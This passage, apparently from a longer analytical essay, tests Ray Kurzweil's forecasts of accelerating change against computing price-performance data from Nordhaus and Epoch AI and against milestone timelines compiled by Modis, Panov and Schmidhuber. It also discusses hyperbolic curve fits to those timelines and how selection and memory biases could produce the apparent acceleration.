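| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
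| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The first row is the least reliable. Nordhaus had price and performance data he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 pre-1940 technologies, and estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. When he compares typical machines from successive eras instead, he finds that costs fell by one to five per cent a year. A doubling every three years from 1910 to 1945 would have made computing more than 3,000 times cheaper, but Nordhaus thinks the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five rounds against the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan.

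Part of the disagreement comes from where Kurzweil ends his first period. The years from 1910 to 1950 include the first electronic computers, so a single average mixes a long stretch of slow growth with a sudden jump.

In Nordhaus's data, the doubling time after 1945 lengthens from a year and a half to more than three years, then drops to about one year. He could not explain the slowdown. It does not fit a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shortening, although the two fastest postwar decades come late in the record, as Kurzweil would expect. A fair description might be a break around 1944 followed by fast but uneven exponential growth.

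The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of performance test. Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. Performance per dollar improved by 38 per cent a year on one test and 24 per cent on the other, and he could not find out why they differed. This gap is nearly as large as some of the differences between decades that people want to explain.

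Statisticians can also keep only the machines that beat everything before them. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) did this for six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, most of them going back to the nineteenth century. It rejected the plain exponential in all six cases, which is the best statistical support for Kurzweil's claim that progress had accelerated.

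It gives weaker support to his particular curve, the double exponential, which did worse than a hyperbola in four of the six series. Two exponentials joined at a break did better than the hyperbola in five. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences too small to rank the curves, and the hyperbolas' end dates too uncertain to be meaningful. They quote Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", so they had the fitting procedure choose the break. Even so, they expected a curve with one break to forecast poorly, since another break could occur.

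### What has happened since 2001

Some critics thought Kurzweil's doubling times were too short from the start. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, argued that people had stretched Gordon Moore's observation about transistor counts far beyond what Moore claimed. Kling summarises Tuomi's data as pointing to a doubling time of perhaps three years and adds that the difference matters greatly for forecasts as long as Kurzweil's. Over the 44 years from 2001 to 2045, computing power would grow by a factor of about 18 trillion if it doubled every year, but only 26,000 if it doubled every three years. Nordhaus's figures don't support so slow a rate for the 1990s, though they do show that it can last for a decade.

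The more serious problem for Kurzweil is a recent slowdown. Accounting for new types of chip and cloud computing, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

The research organisation Epoch AI has measured the chips that companies buy to train and run AI. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Under Kurzweil's formula, it would by then be doubling about every eleven months.

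Three years is a short window, and growth within it was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A longer comparison supports the result from the full three years, not the annual doubling that a series starting in mid-2024 would show. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, on sale from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 of 2016. That is one doubling every 1.7 years, whereas Kurzweil's formula predicts a gain of nearly 800 times over the same nine years.

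These are specialised chips, so their growth rate is not strictly comparable with that of the general-purpose machines in Nordhaus's series. The measured rate also depends on the unit. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, while newer chips often run faster on shorter, less precise ones. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip doesn't score higher merely by switching to shorter numbers. Counting operations without this adjustment shows faster progress.

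Kurzweil's recent figures also show slower growth than his formula gives. Kurzweil (2024) writes in *La singolarità è più vicina*, the Italian edition of *The Singularity Is Nearer*, that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the 2005 book appeared. If the comparison runs to 2023, where his chart ends, computing per dollar doubled every 16 months. Annual doubling would have multiplied it by about 260,000 over that period, and the formula by about 220,000.

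The new chart covers 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil describes it as approximately a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is a plain exponential. He leaves out earlier devices to make the machines more comparable. This is reasonable, but it also removes the slow early growth that had bent the old curve. He adds that rough estimates extend the trend back at least to the 1880s, although Nordhaus found hardly any trend in that period.

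### The end of Moore's law

Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 because transistor features would then be just a few atoms wide, and engineers would be unable to print them any smaller. Among the three-dimensional successors, he was particularly hopeful about carbon nanotubes. He wrote that a cubic inch of them would be a million times more powerful than the human brain.

The slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found began a few years before Kurzweil's deadline, so he seems to have judged the old method's limits fairly well. But the chips in Epoch AI's series are still silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology on his list, with many more arithmetic units working in parallel. A defender could call this parallel design the new paradigm he predicted. In that case the replacement arrived, but price-performance has since grown more slowly than in the 1990s. Kurzweil forecast this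 replacement, whereas he identified the earlier four in hindsight.

### Spending is not price-performance

The computing power used to train AI systems has grown much faster than computing power per dollar, mostly because spending has risen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen by 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar by 1.49 times. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

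This growth helps explain why AI systems have improved faster than chips have become cheaper, but it doesn't show that $1,000 buys more computing power. Spending also runs into limits sooner. If costs kept rising at that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $28 trillion in ten years, close to a year's output of the United States.

### A brain for a thousand dollars

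In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain "around the year 2023". He put that capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He said his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. AI chips working with low-precision numbers are therefore a fair test of the forecast, and probably a generous one.

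In 2023, the leading AI chip was Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI prices at $30,000. Epoch AI's figures imply a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on eight-bit numbers, a tenth of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain. Matching that estimate took ten chips, which cost $300,000, or 300 times the $1,000 he forecast.

Epoch AI's prices stop at the end of 2025, so the closest comparison for 2026 is the GB300, the chip buyers were then spending the most on. At its price, a brain's worth of computing cost about $110,000. Kurzweil's formula predicts that $1,000 would buy more than five brains' worth by the start of 2026, so its error had grown to a factor of about 600. The cheapest chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, lowers the cost of a brain's worth to about $44,000, but that counts only what Google pays to have the chip made.

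Adjusting for inflation since 2001 reduces these errors by a little less than half. The comparison is lenient in other ways, since it uses theoretical peak speeds and leaves out the price of the rest of the computer. If computing power per dollar grew by 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in about 2037.

A lower estimate of the brain's capacity changes the result considerably. Kurzweil had already used 2 × 10¹⁶ in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and he used about 10¹⁴ in the 2024 book. The table applies these estimates, and the one from the 2005 book, to his 2001 formula and to the two Nvidia chips. The last row multiplies the original estimate by 100.

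| Calculations per second in one brain | Date the formula gives for $1,000 | Cost on the H100, 2023 | Cost on the GB300, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (2024) | mid-2016 | $1,500 | $560 |
| 10¹⁶ (2005) | late 2022 | $150,000 | $56,000 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (1999 and 2001) | late 2023 | $300,000 | $110,000 |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ | mid-2029 | $30 million | $11 million |

The 2024 estimate makes the forecast for 2023 look almost right because it lowers the target, but it does not make the curve any more accurate. With that lower estimate of the brain's computing power, the 2001 formula would have predicted 2016, when 10¹⁴ operations per second cost roughly $21,000 on that year's Nvidia chip, the P100.

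Kurzweil estimated that an error of a factor of 100 would move the date by only about six years, and the table supports this in both directions. But his estimate assumes that computing power doubles about every eleven months. At Epoch AI's rate, a 100-fold increase takes eleven or twelve years, so the same error would move the date about twice as far as he thought.

The slower rate is a bigger problem for the 2045 date, which depends on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 per cent a year from the GB300's level, $1,000 will buy about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second in 2045. By the 2001 estimate, that equals about seventeen human brains, rather than the billions required for Kurzweil's argument. Cheaper hardware alone won't produce his singularity by then unless the doubling time falls sharply, although better software or higher spending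 could make up some of the difference.

### What the long trend proves

Kurzweil replies that these fluctuations are small compared with the whole record. In the talks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that price-performance has grown exponentially since 1939, in war and in peace, and that nobody looking at the chart can tell where vacuum tubes replaced relays or integrated circuits replaced transistors. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* puts the gain at 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, only two doublings short of Kurzweil's own total.

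This record is a strong argument against expecting computing to stall because one kind of hardware is near its limits. The same prediction about vacuum tubes would have been wrong. Even the recent rate makes computing more than fifty times cheaper in a decade. The record supports continued exponential growth fairly well, but it gives much less support to a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

It is also unclear how much the changes of technology contributed. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the three decades before his study came from improving one basic design, the stored-program computer of 1946, using microprocessors descended from Intel's first in 1971. The fastest decade he found, 1985 to 1995, falls within that period. This suggests that progress in computing can speed up without a new paradigm, and that a slowdown need not mean ideas for new paradigms have run out.

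The trend is much weaker evidence about technology in general, because computing is an extreme case. Nordhaus finds that its productivity gains since 1945 are far larger than those of any other good or service on record. The price of electricity fell by 6 per cent a year relative to wages in the half-century after its introduction, while the price of computing power fell by 47 per cent a year over the six decades after the Second World War.

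Calculations are an input, so doing a thousand times as many need not make anything else a thousand times better. Nordhaus thinks the value of an additional calculation probably fell by about as much as its price. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 per cent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000, so for decades even very large gains in computing could add little to general prosperity. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) took Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law seriously and saw no sign that progress in computing was slowing, but found no advance in biotechnology in the previous few decades comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

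## Timelines of milestones and the dates fitted to them

Computing is too recent and too unusual to support a claim about all of history. For that claim, Kurzweil and others rely on timelines of milestones. Some of these timelines run from the formation of the galaxy to the internet.

### How the charts work

To make one of these charts, the compiler lists the milestones with their ages and plots the gap from each milestone to the next against the milestone's age. On one widely used list, the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated 5.1 million years ago and the first stone tools appeared 2.2 million years ago. The gap is 2.9 million years, so the separation becomes a point at 5.1 million on the horizontal axis and 2.9 million on the vertical. The same list puts the industrial revolution 225 years ago and modern physics 100 years ago, which gives a point at 225 and 125. Both axes have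 to be logarithmic to show these two points clearly on one page.

If each gap is the same fraction of the age, the points form a straight line at forty-five degrees, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Part of this slope comes from the method. A gap can't be longer than the age of the milestone that starts it, because the next milestone has already happened. So no point can lie above the diagonal, and the longest possible gap shrinks as the list approaches the present, whichever events it contains.

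Kurzweil's best-known version, "Countdown to Singularity", runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. *The Singularity Is Near* plots it with two logarithmic axes, where the points follow a fairly straight line, and again with an ordinary time axis, where the gap between milestones falls slowly for billions of years and then drops almost vertically at the right-hand edge. Kurzweil calls the trend exponential, but exponential shortening would give a straight line on the second chart, so the gaps must have shrunk faster than that. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term social change at HSE University in Moscow, makes this point in a re-analysis of the data. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) adds that the source of Kurzweil's list is entirely obscure.

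Another of Kurzweil's charts plots fifteen lists of milestones, including those of the astronomer Carl Sagan, *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The lists contain different events, but their points scatter around a common line. Kurzweil uses this to answer the objection that a single list reflects one person's taste. The lists are not fully independent, because two are by the forecaster Theodore Modis, who drew on several of the others.

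### Three lists

Modis, a physicist by training, compiled the list used in the examples above. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he started from thirteen sets of milestones. Twelve came from other people and one was his own, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. His sources included popular science books, a museum timeline, a university website and a private communication from the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer.

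Modis merged events that fell close together into one "canonical milestone" and averaged their dates, which explains some odd entries. One milestone, dated to 54.6 million years ago, combines the extinction of the dinosaurs with the first primates, though the extinction happened about 11 million years earlier. Another, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion, when most major groups of animals appeared, with the first trees and reptiles. Kurzweil reproduced the list without its first entry, the Big Bang, leaving 27 milestones.

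The Russian physicist Alexander Panov built his list at about the same time as Modis, without knowing of Modis's list. It has 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. They include a burst of new ape species about 22.5 million years ago and the Neanderthals' first burials. Korotayev compared the two lists' references and found no source in common. Of Panov's 30 sources, 27 were in Russian, including nine translations. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, and Panov has seven. Korotayev considers the match between them very weak.

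In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set an end date of 2040 and counted backwards in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans begin to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before the end (about 38,900 BC), the bow and arrow appears at 256 lifetimes (about 18,400 BC), and farming begins at 128 (about 8200 BC). Each interval is half the one before.

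The table compares the three lists over the last ten thousand years or so, counting Modis's ages back from 2000.

| Milestone | Modis | Panov | Schmidhuber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 9000 BC | 10,000–7000 BC | 8200 BC |
| Writing and the first states | 2900 BC | 4000–3000 BC | 3100 BC |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 440 BC | 800–500 BC | 520 BC |
| Fall of Rome, spread of Islam | AD 560 | AD 400–630 | AD 760 |
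| Renaissance, printing in Europe | 1461 | 1450–1550 | 1400 |
| Steam power | 1775 | 1830–1840 | 1720 |
| Electricity, combustion engines | 1900 | no separate entry | 1880 |
| Postwar science and computers | 1950 | 1950 | 1960 |
| Globalisation of information, the web | 1995 | 1991 | 2000 |

The lists agree much better here than for prehistory, but some entries are imprecise. Schmidhuber asks readers to allow an error of not much more than 10 per cent on each date. His entry for 1400, 640 years before the end date, includes both the Mongol Empire at its largest, around 1280, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. Both are nearly 20 per cent off the 640-year figure, one earlier and one later.

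Schmidhuber had earlier noticed a similar pattern in computing. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, Charles Babbage's design for a programmable machine from the 1830s, the theory of computation and the first working computers from 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web from 1990. The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years, so he expected the next radical change by 2015. Schmidhuber's paper *2006* (2007), written for AI's fiftieth anniversary, filled in two later entries on the longer list. By 2020, many computers would have more raw power than a human brain, and around 2030 self-improving machines might begin a runaway evolution. These entries are forecasts, so they can't count as evidence that the halving continues. Schmidhuber also suspects that the whole pattern may come from how people remember the past.

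### Curves fitted to the lists

Korotayev turned each gap into a milestone rate by dividing one by the gap, and then fitted a hyperbola to the rates. The results first appeared in a journal version, Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Bellina and colleagues restate them as follows, where t is the calendar year:

Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

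Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

The curve for Modis's list gives about one milestone per century around 1829, 200 years before the fitted date, one per thousand years around AD 29, and one per million years two million years ago. Schmidhuber's list follows the same kind of curve by design, because each gap is half the time remaining, which gives a rate of 2/(2040 − t). Two lists built without this rule come strikingly close to a numerator of 2.

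Kurzweil's exponential fits far worse than a hyperbola. For Modis's list, Korotayev reports an R² of 0.999 for the hyperbola and 0.28 for the best exponential, where 1 is a perfect fit. That exponential would put today's rate at about one milestone every 140,000 years. If these lists are a fair record of history, the pattern in them is hyperbolic.

Because the rates span about eight powers of ten, a curve can have a near-perfect R² of 0.999 and still miss individual gaps by a wide margin. On Modis's list, a typical gap differs from the prediction by about a fifth, and the gap after the first stone tools is more than 50% longer than predicted.

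The fitted date is even less secure, because very little of the data affects it. Moving it from 2029 to 2049 would lengthen the predicted gap after the invention of farming by only 0.2 per cent and the gap after the Renaissance by 3.5 per cent. The change exceeds 5 per cent only for the gaps that start in 1775, 1900 and 1950. The date therefore depends largely on these three gaps, and gaps on this list often differ from the curve by a fifth.

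Other fits to the same lists give different dates. Bellina and colleagues find 2016 for Panov's list, with a margin of about three years, instead of 2027. For Modis's list they find 2058, with a margin of 18 years. They think the differences probably come from the fitting methods. A slide from Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, dates the "Panov–Diakonov singularity" to 2004, with each phase 2.67 times shorter than the last. Korotayev is impressed that a hyperbola fitted in 1960 to world population gave 2026, but he attributes much of the close agreement in dates to coincidence.

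The two formulas describe the past about equally well but give very different rates for December 2026. If the fitted dates mean the first day of 2029 and of 2027, then on 1 December the curve for Modis's list gives one milestone a year and the curve for Panov's list gives 22. The rate on Panov's curve passes 40 a year by the middle of the month and becomes infinite at midnight on New Year's Eve. The two-year difference between the fitted dates has little effect on the curves for most of history but a large effect near those dates.

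The formulas are easier to judge by the milestones they imply. Starting from Modis's internet milestone in 1995, the waits are about 17, 8, 4 and 2 years, so new milestones fall around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Starting from 1991, Panov's curve gives milestones around 2010, 2019, 2023 and 2025, and then three more by early November 2026. Each should be comparable to the origin of farming or the fall of Rome. Even someone who counts several advances in AI would struggle to name seven such changes since 1991, three of them within a single year. Panov's curve may fit his list well, but it is no longer a credible forecast.

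### A twenty-year error

Part of the disagreement about Modis's list seems to come from a dating mistake. Bellina and colleagues say that the ages in both Modis's and Panov's lists count back from 2020. This works for Panov's list, where an age of 70 years puts the information revolution in 1950. But it dates Modis's milestones too late, putting the internet and the human genome in 2015, DNA's structure and the first satellite in 1970, and modern physics and the aeroplane in 1920.

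Counting from 2000 gives the much more plausible dates of 1995, 1950 and 1900. Korotayev also quotes Modis as saying that he took 2000 as the present, though he suspects that a few ages came from an earlier draft. The ages in the appendix are identical to Modis's, so Bellina and colleagues appear to have copied them without adding twenty years.

With this corrected, every date they derive from Modis's list is twenty years earlier. The fitted date moves from 2058 to 2038, which is closer to Korotayev's 2029 and well within their margin of error. The next two milestones in their stepped model move from 2045 to 2025 and from 2065 to 2045.

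### Modis's S-curve

Modis thinks his own list of milestones shows that change is near its peak. He measures a milestone's importance by multiplying the complexity it added by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to that time, so a shorter gap means a bigger jump in complexity.

He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to these jumps. He preferred the S-curve because of "the quality of the fits and common sense". Growth on an S-curve is fastest halfway up, and he concluded that complexity was already growing at its maximum rate.

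The data give Modis some support. The gap starting in 1900 is 50 years and the one starting in 1950 is 45, so the gaps had almost stopped shortening. But this evidence depends heavily on the last gap. If he had counted the personal computer as a separate milestone in 1975, the last gaps would have been 50, 25 and 20 years, and the slowdown would have been much harder to see.

In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* two decades later, Modis wrote that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-curve put the next one around 2033. He judged that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared. Counted from 1995, the intervals between them are 13, 7 and 3 years, each roughly half the one before. Modis calls the curve exponential, but intervals that shrink this way make the milestones converge on a finite date, in this case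 in the early 2020s.

Modis's position on the S-curve has since become less clear. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as the latest milestone and considers it about as important as the internet. Using a list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, he still places the peak of complexity at about the present, and he now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

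If AI became a milestone in the early 2020s, it came later than the exponential predicted and about ten years earlier than the S-curve predicted. That would be less than 30 years after the internet, which came 45 years after the previous milestone, so the gaps on Modis's list would still be shrinking. The corrected stepped model, which puts the next milestone in 2025, is closer than either of his curves. But this is only one milestone, and Modis chose it after the event.

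### A turning point

Korotayev accepts the hyperbola as a description of the past but does not expect change to become infinitely fast around 2029. He reads the fitted date as an inflection point, after which the pace of global evolution slows over the long term. He compares this pace with population, which stopped following its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the fitted date, and argues that milestones have also begun to slow.

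Panov likewise expects the old pattern of acceleration to end, and writes about the "post-singular" development that would follow. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, the historian Akop Nazaretyan (2017) extrapolates the same trend to a more dramatic outcome, a "polyfurcation" around mid-century, when history could branch in several directions. Korotayev thinks the calculations give no grounds for expecting such a transformation on schedule.

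Bellina and colleagues object to both readings. Their equations don't include resource shortages or any other outside limit, so the fitted date has practically no connection with whatever would cause a slowdown. They also see no direct evidence that growth will continue at its past rate until some great transition.

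## Whether the milestones were chosen to fit

A date fitted to a list of milestones can be no more reliable than the list. Critics say the compilers created the acceleration by choosing which events to include. The acceleration would then be a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how people picked the data and not from what happened. Many people call this cherry-picking, but a commenter under *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that the charge is much less useful if it isn't specific.

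A list of milestones could be biased in at least four ways. People have better records and memories of recent events. Compilers may merge old events into large units while splitting recent ones. They may also copy one another, or pick events to match a curve. Only the last of these requires a compiler to want a particular answer, so an honest compiler could still produce a biased list.

### Better records of recent times

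In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) recalls someone telling him to add Facebook to his list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. He wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone a thousand years from now will know what Facebook was. The further back a society looks, the fewer events it remembers as important. Modis suggests that this alone could explain why recent milestones crowd together, in which case there may be no large-scale acceleration.

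Modis's own list gives some grounds for the suspicion. It has only two milestones between the origin of life four billion years ago and the Cambrian explosion, about 3.5 billion years later. Most living things were then microscopic and left few fossils, so biologists may have missed changes as large as later ones. The S-curve that Modis prefers covers 15 billion years and peaks in the mid-1990s, during his own career. He concludes that people born in the 1940s live at the only time in the history of the universe when one lifetime can include three milestones. Such a recent peak would be a remarkable coincidence in an unbiased record, but a record that favors recent events would produce one whenever it was compiled.

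Forgetting can't explain all of the apparent acceleration, though. Stone tools survive well, and archaeologists have found hand axes of much the same basic design spanning more than a million years. If their makers had gone through changes as large and frequent as those of the last ten thousand years, some trace would probably remain. So some of the acceleration is real, but we can infer little from the hand axes about the shape of the curve.

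### Large old units and small recent ones

Modis started with 302 milestones and looked for clusters among them, using longer time intervals for older events. This produced 28 canonical milestones. The table lists seven of them, with standard approximate dates to show how far apart some of the events merged into one milestone are.

| Age of milestone (years) | Two of the events merged in it | Years between them | Share of the milestone's age |
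|---|---|---|---|
| 430 million | Cambrian explosion, first reptiles | 225 million | 52% |
| 210 million | First dinosaurs, first birds | 80 million | 38% |
| 1,440 | Fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 160 | 11% |
| 539 | Printing press, scientific method | 170 | 32% |
| About 225 | Watt's steam engine, French Revolution | 20 | 9% |
| 100 | Motor car, modern physics | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | Second World War, Sputnik | 18 | 36% |

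The events merged into a single milestone get closer together as the list approaches the present. The gap between them falls from 225 million years to 18 years, but it stays between about a tenth and a half of the milestone's age.

Merging of this kind can create a hyperbola even when events occur at a steady rate. Suppose that equally important events have happened every ten years for the last 10,230 years. Someone compiling a list treats everything from 10 to just under 20 years old as one milestone, everything from 20 to just under 40 as the next, and so on. The list then has ten milestones, of which the newest contains one event and the oldest contains 512. If each milestone is dated by the average of its events, every gap between milestones is half as long as the one before.

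Modis based his intervals on clusters in the data rather than on a rule this mechanical. But intervals that widen with age still group together old events that would be kept separate if they were recent.

The splitting is easiest to see in human ancestry. Eight consecutive milestones on Modis's list, from the first hominids 28.5 million years ago to modern humans, are branches of the ape and human family. Kurzweil's chart likewise has separate steps for mammals, primates and humans. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that the ancestry of cows has similar divisions, so cows kept pace with primates for the first few billion years of the chart. A defender can answer that Kurzweil's law concerns the line that led to technology, not the one that led to cows. That is reasonable, but it means the compiler chose the line after seeing how it ended, so the chart can't show that evolution in general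 was speeding up towards technology.

### Fifteen lists and twelve sources

Kurzweil's main answer to this criticism is his chart of fifteen lists. Modis points out in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that all of these data came from two of his own articles. By his later count, only twelve of the lists are independent. Paul Boyer had sent him one without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The lists already in his collection heavily influenced both. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the other lists as a fifteenth. An average can't differ much from the lists that went into it, so including it made the agreement look closer without adding evidence.

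Modis also complains that Kurzweil neither checked the data nor estimated their uncertainty. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only one dated list, Carl Sagan's, covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Most of the others came from specialists who each concentrated on one discipline.

Combining specialists' lists of milestones can produce an apparent acceleration. Suppose a geologist, an archaeologist, a historian and a computer scientist each name ten events, spread evenly over the last billion years, million years, ten thousand years and hundred years respectively. The typical gaps between events are then 100 million years, 100,000 years, 1,000 years and 10 years. The combined list shows a sharp acceleration that none of the four found in their own field.

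Even twelve lists from separate sources are weaker evidence than they look, because their compilers may share the same errors. Averaging the lists would reduce unrelated errors to less than a third of their size, but it would leave a shared error unchanged. Korotayev's finding that Modis and Panov used no common source is strong evidence against direct copying, but both could still have been taught to divide history by the same few revolutions (farming, writing, printing, steam). Schmidhuber similarly points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary and so presumably share a bias that people of past ages might not have had.

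### Events picked to match

Schmidhuber, born in 1963, writes that he would very much like to witness the end date and should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He warns that this may lead him to find patterns that fit his wishes and to ignore others.

His method leaves plenty of room for choosing milestones to fit. The halving rule fixes the dates in advance, and an event qualifies if it misses a date by no more than about 10 per cent of the time between that date and 2040. For the entry at 1400, the range is 1336 to 1464. For the start of farming, it is about two thousand years wide. Together, the ranges cover about 29 per cent of each doubling, and each is long enough to contain something important.

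The events that fall between the ranges are more revealing. They include both world wars, the French Revolution, and the development of the theory of computation and the first working program-controlled computers from 1931 to 1941. Schmidhuber treats this computing work as a turning point in his separate list of computing breakthroughs. It came about a century before 2040, but the nearest places on his long list are at 80 and 160 years. Printing, however, has two entries, one for China and one for Europe.

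The wording of the entries has also changed while the dates stayed the same. The 2006 version puts the start of the industrial revolution in the entry for 1720. In the version published a year later, Schmidhuber writes only that the first steam engines prepared the way for it. The later wording is more accurate, but the change shows how easily an entry can keep its date when its contents change. The three lists compared in the previous section date steam power to 1720, 1775 and the 1830s, and a compiler could defend any of these by choosing the first steam engines, Watt's engine or the railways.

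Kurzweil's source notes for *Countdown to Singularity* cite several specialist papers on the earliest traces of life. These papers support the date of that event, but accurate dating can't settle the dispute over which events belong on the chart.

### How memory could produce a hyperbola

Schmidhuber admits a motive, but he also suggests a general mechanism, in which individual memories and history books give equal space to each doubling of distance into the past. For example, the period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period from four to eight lifetimes ago, which is twice as long. He adds that this may be why there have always been many prophets who think the end is near.

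The consequence for a list of milestones follows directly. Let n be the number of events that a compiler records for each doubling of age. Between the ages of a and 2a there are n events in a span of a years, an average of n/a per year. Going back to twice the age halves the rate. The smooth curve with this property is

rate = k/(now − t), where k = n/ln 2, or about 1.44n

This has the same form as the hyperbolas Korotayev fitted, except that the end date is the compiler's own present. It requires no acceleration in history.

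The numerators in Korotayev's fits, 2.054 and 1.886, are close to 2 because the lists have about one event per doubling of age. With exactly that spacing, as on Schmidhuber's list, each gap is half the age of the event that opens it, which gives a numerator of 2. This is higher than 1.44 because the rate changes during the gap. The numerator depends mainly on how long a list the compiler wants. A list with twice as many entries as Modis's over the same period would give a numerator of about three.

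Schmidhuber illustrates the effect with an imaginary historian in 1525. This historian remembers European printing in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. Continuing the series gives waits of 12, 6 and 3 years, for events in about 1528, 1534 and 1537. The whole series adds up to 96 years:

48 + 24 + 12 + 6 + … = 96

so history should converge around 1540. Nothing of the kind happened. Schmidhuber's own list now puts printing, the European voyages and the Reformation in a single entry. Three revolutions have become one in five centuries.

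Schmidhuber invented the example and chose its three events knowing they would fit. It proves that a convincing series could have existed in 1525, but not that historians of the time saw one.

He also mentions another plausible form of forgetting, in which the space for everything older than n years is proportional to 1/n. Each doubling of distance would then get half as much space as the one before it. Equal space per doubling fits Modis's list much better, since the list has roughly one milestone per doubling all the way back.

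The table compares the last four gaps on Modis's list with two curves, to test whether memory explains the pattern as well as a real singularity does. The memory curve assumes one event for each doubling of the time before 2000, the year Modis took as the present. The singularity curve is Korotayev's, which ends in 2029.

| Gap opened in | Length on Modis's list | Memory curve, ending 2000 | Korotayev's curve, ending 2029 |
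|---|---|---|---|
| 1461 | 314 years | 270 | 277 |
| 1775 | 125 years | 112 | 124 |
| 1900 | 50 years | 50 | 63 |
| 1950 | 45 years | 25 | 38 |

The two curves are nearly the same before 1775, and after that they miss in different places. The memory curve fits badly only at the last gap, where it predicts a milestone in about 1975 that Modis does not list. If the personal computer were added there, the memory curve would match the gap from 1950 exactly and miss the next one by about as much as Korotayev's. Much of this list's support for a singularity in 2029 over no acceleration at all therefore depends on whether that one entry is included.

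Schmidhuber observes that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. This could also explain why the date fitted to a list based on memory would fall somewhat after the compiler's present. If compilers hesitate to include events from the last few decades, their lists will have too few recent entries, and the fitted date will move later. Published fits to the lists of Modis and Panov, both compiled in the early 2000s, range from 2004 to about 2038 once Modis's ages are counted from the right year, all within four decades of the time of writing.

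### What the logarithmic chart forces

The slope on a milestone chart comes either from history or from the choice of events, not from the two logarithmic axes. If important events came every hundred years, each point would stand at a height of 100 whatever its age, and the line would be flat. The common complaint that anything looks like a straight line on such axes is therefore wrong about these charts.

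The chart's only constraint is that no point can cross the diagonal, and Modis's points lie close to it. His gaps are typically about half the age, and a factor of two is hard to see on a chart that covers nine or ten powers of ten.

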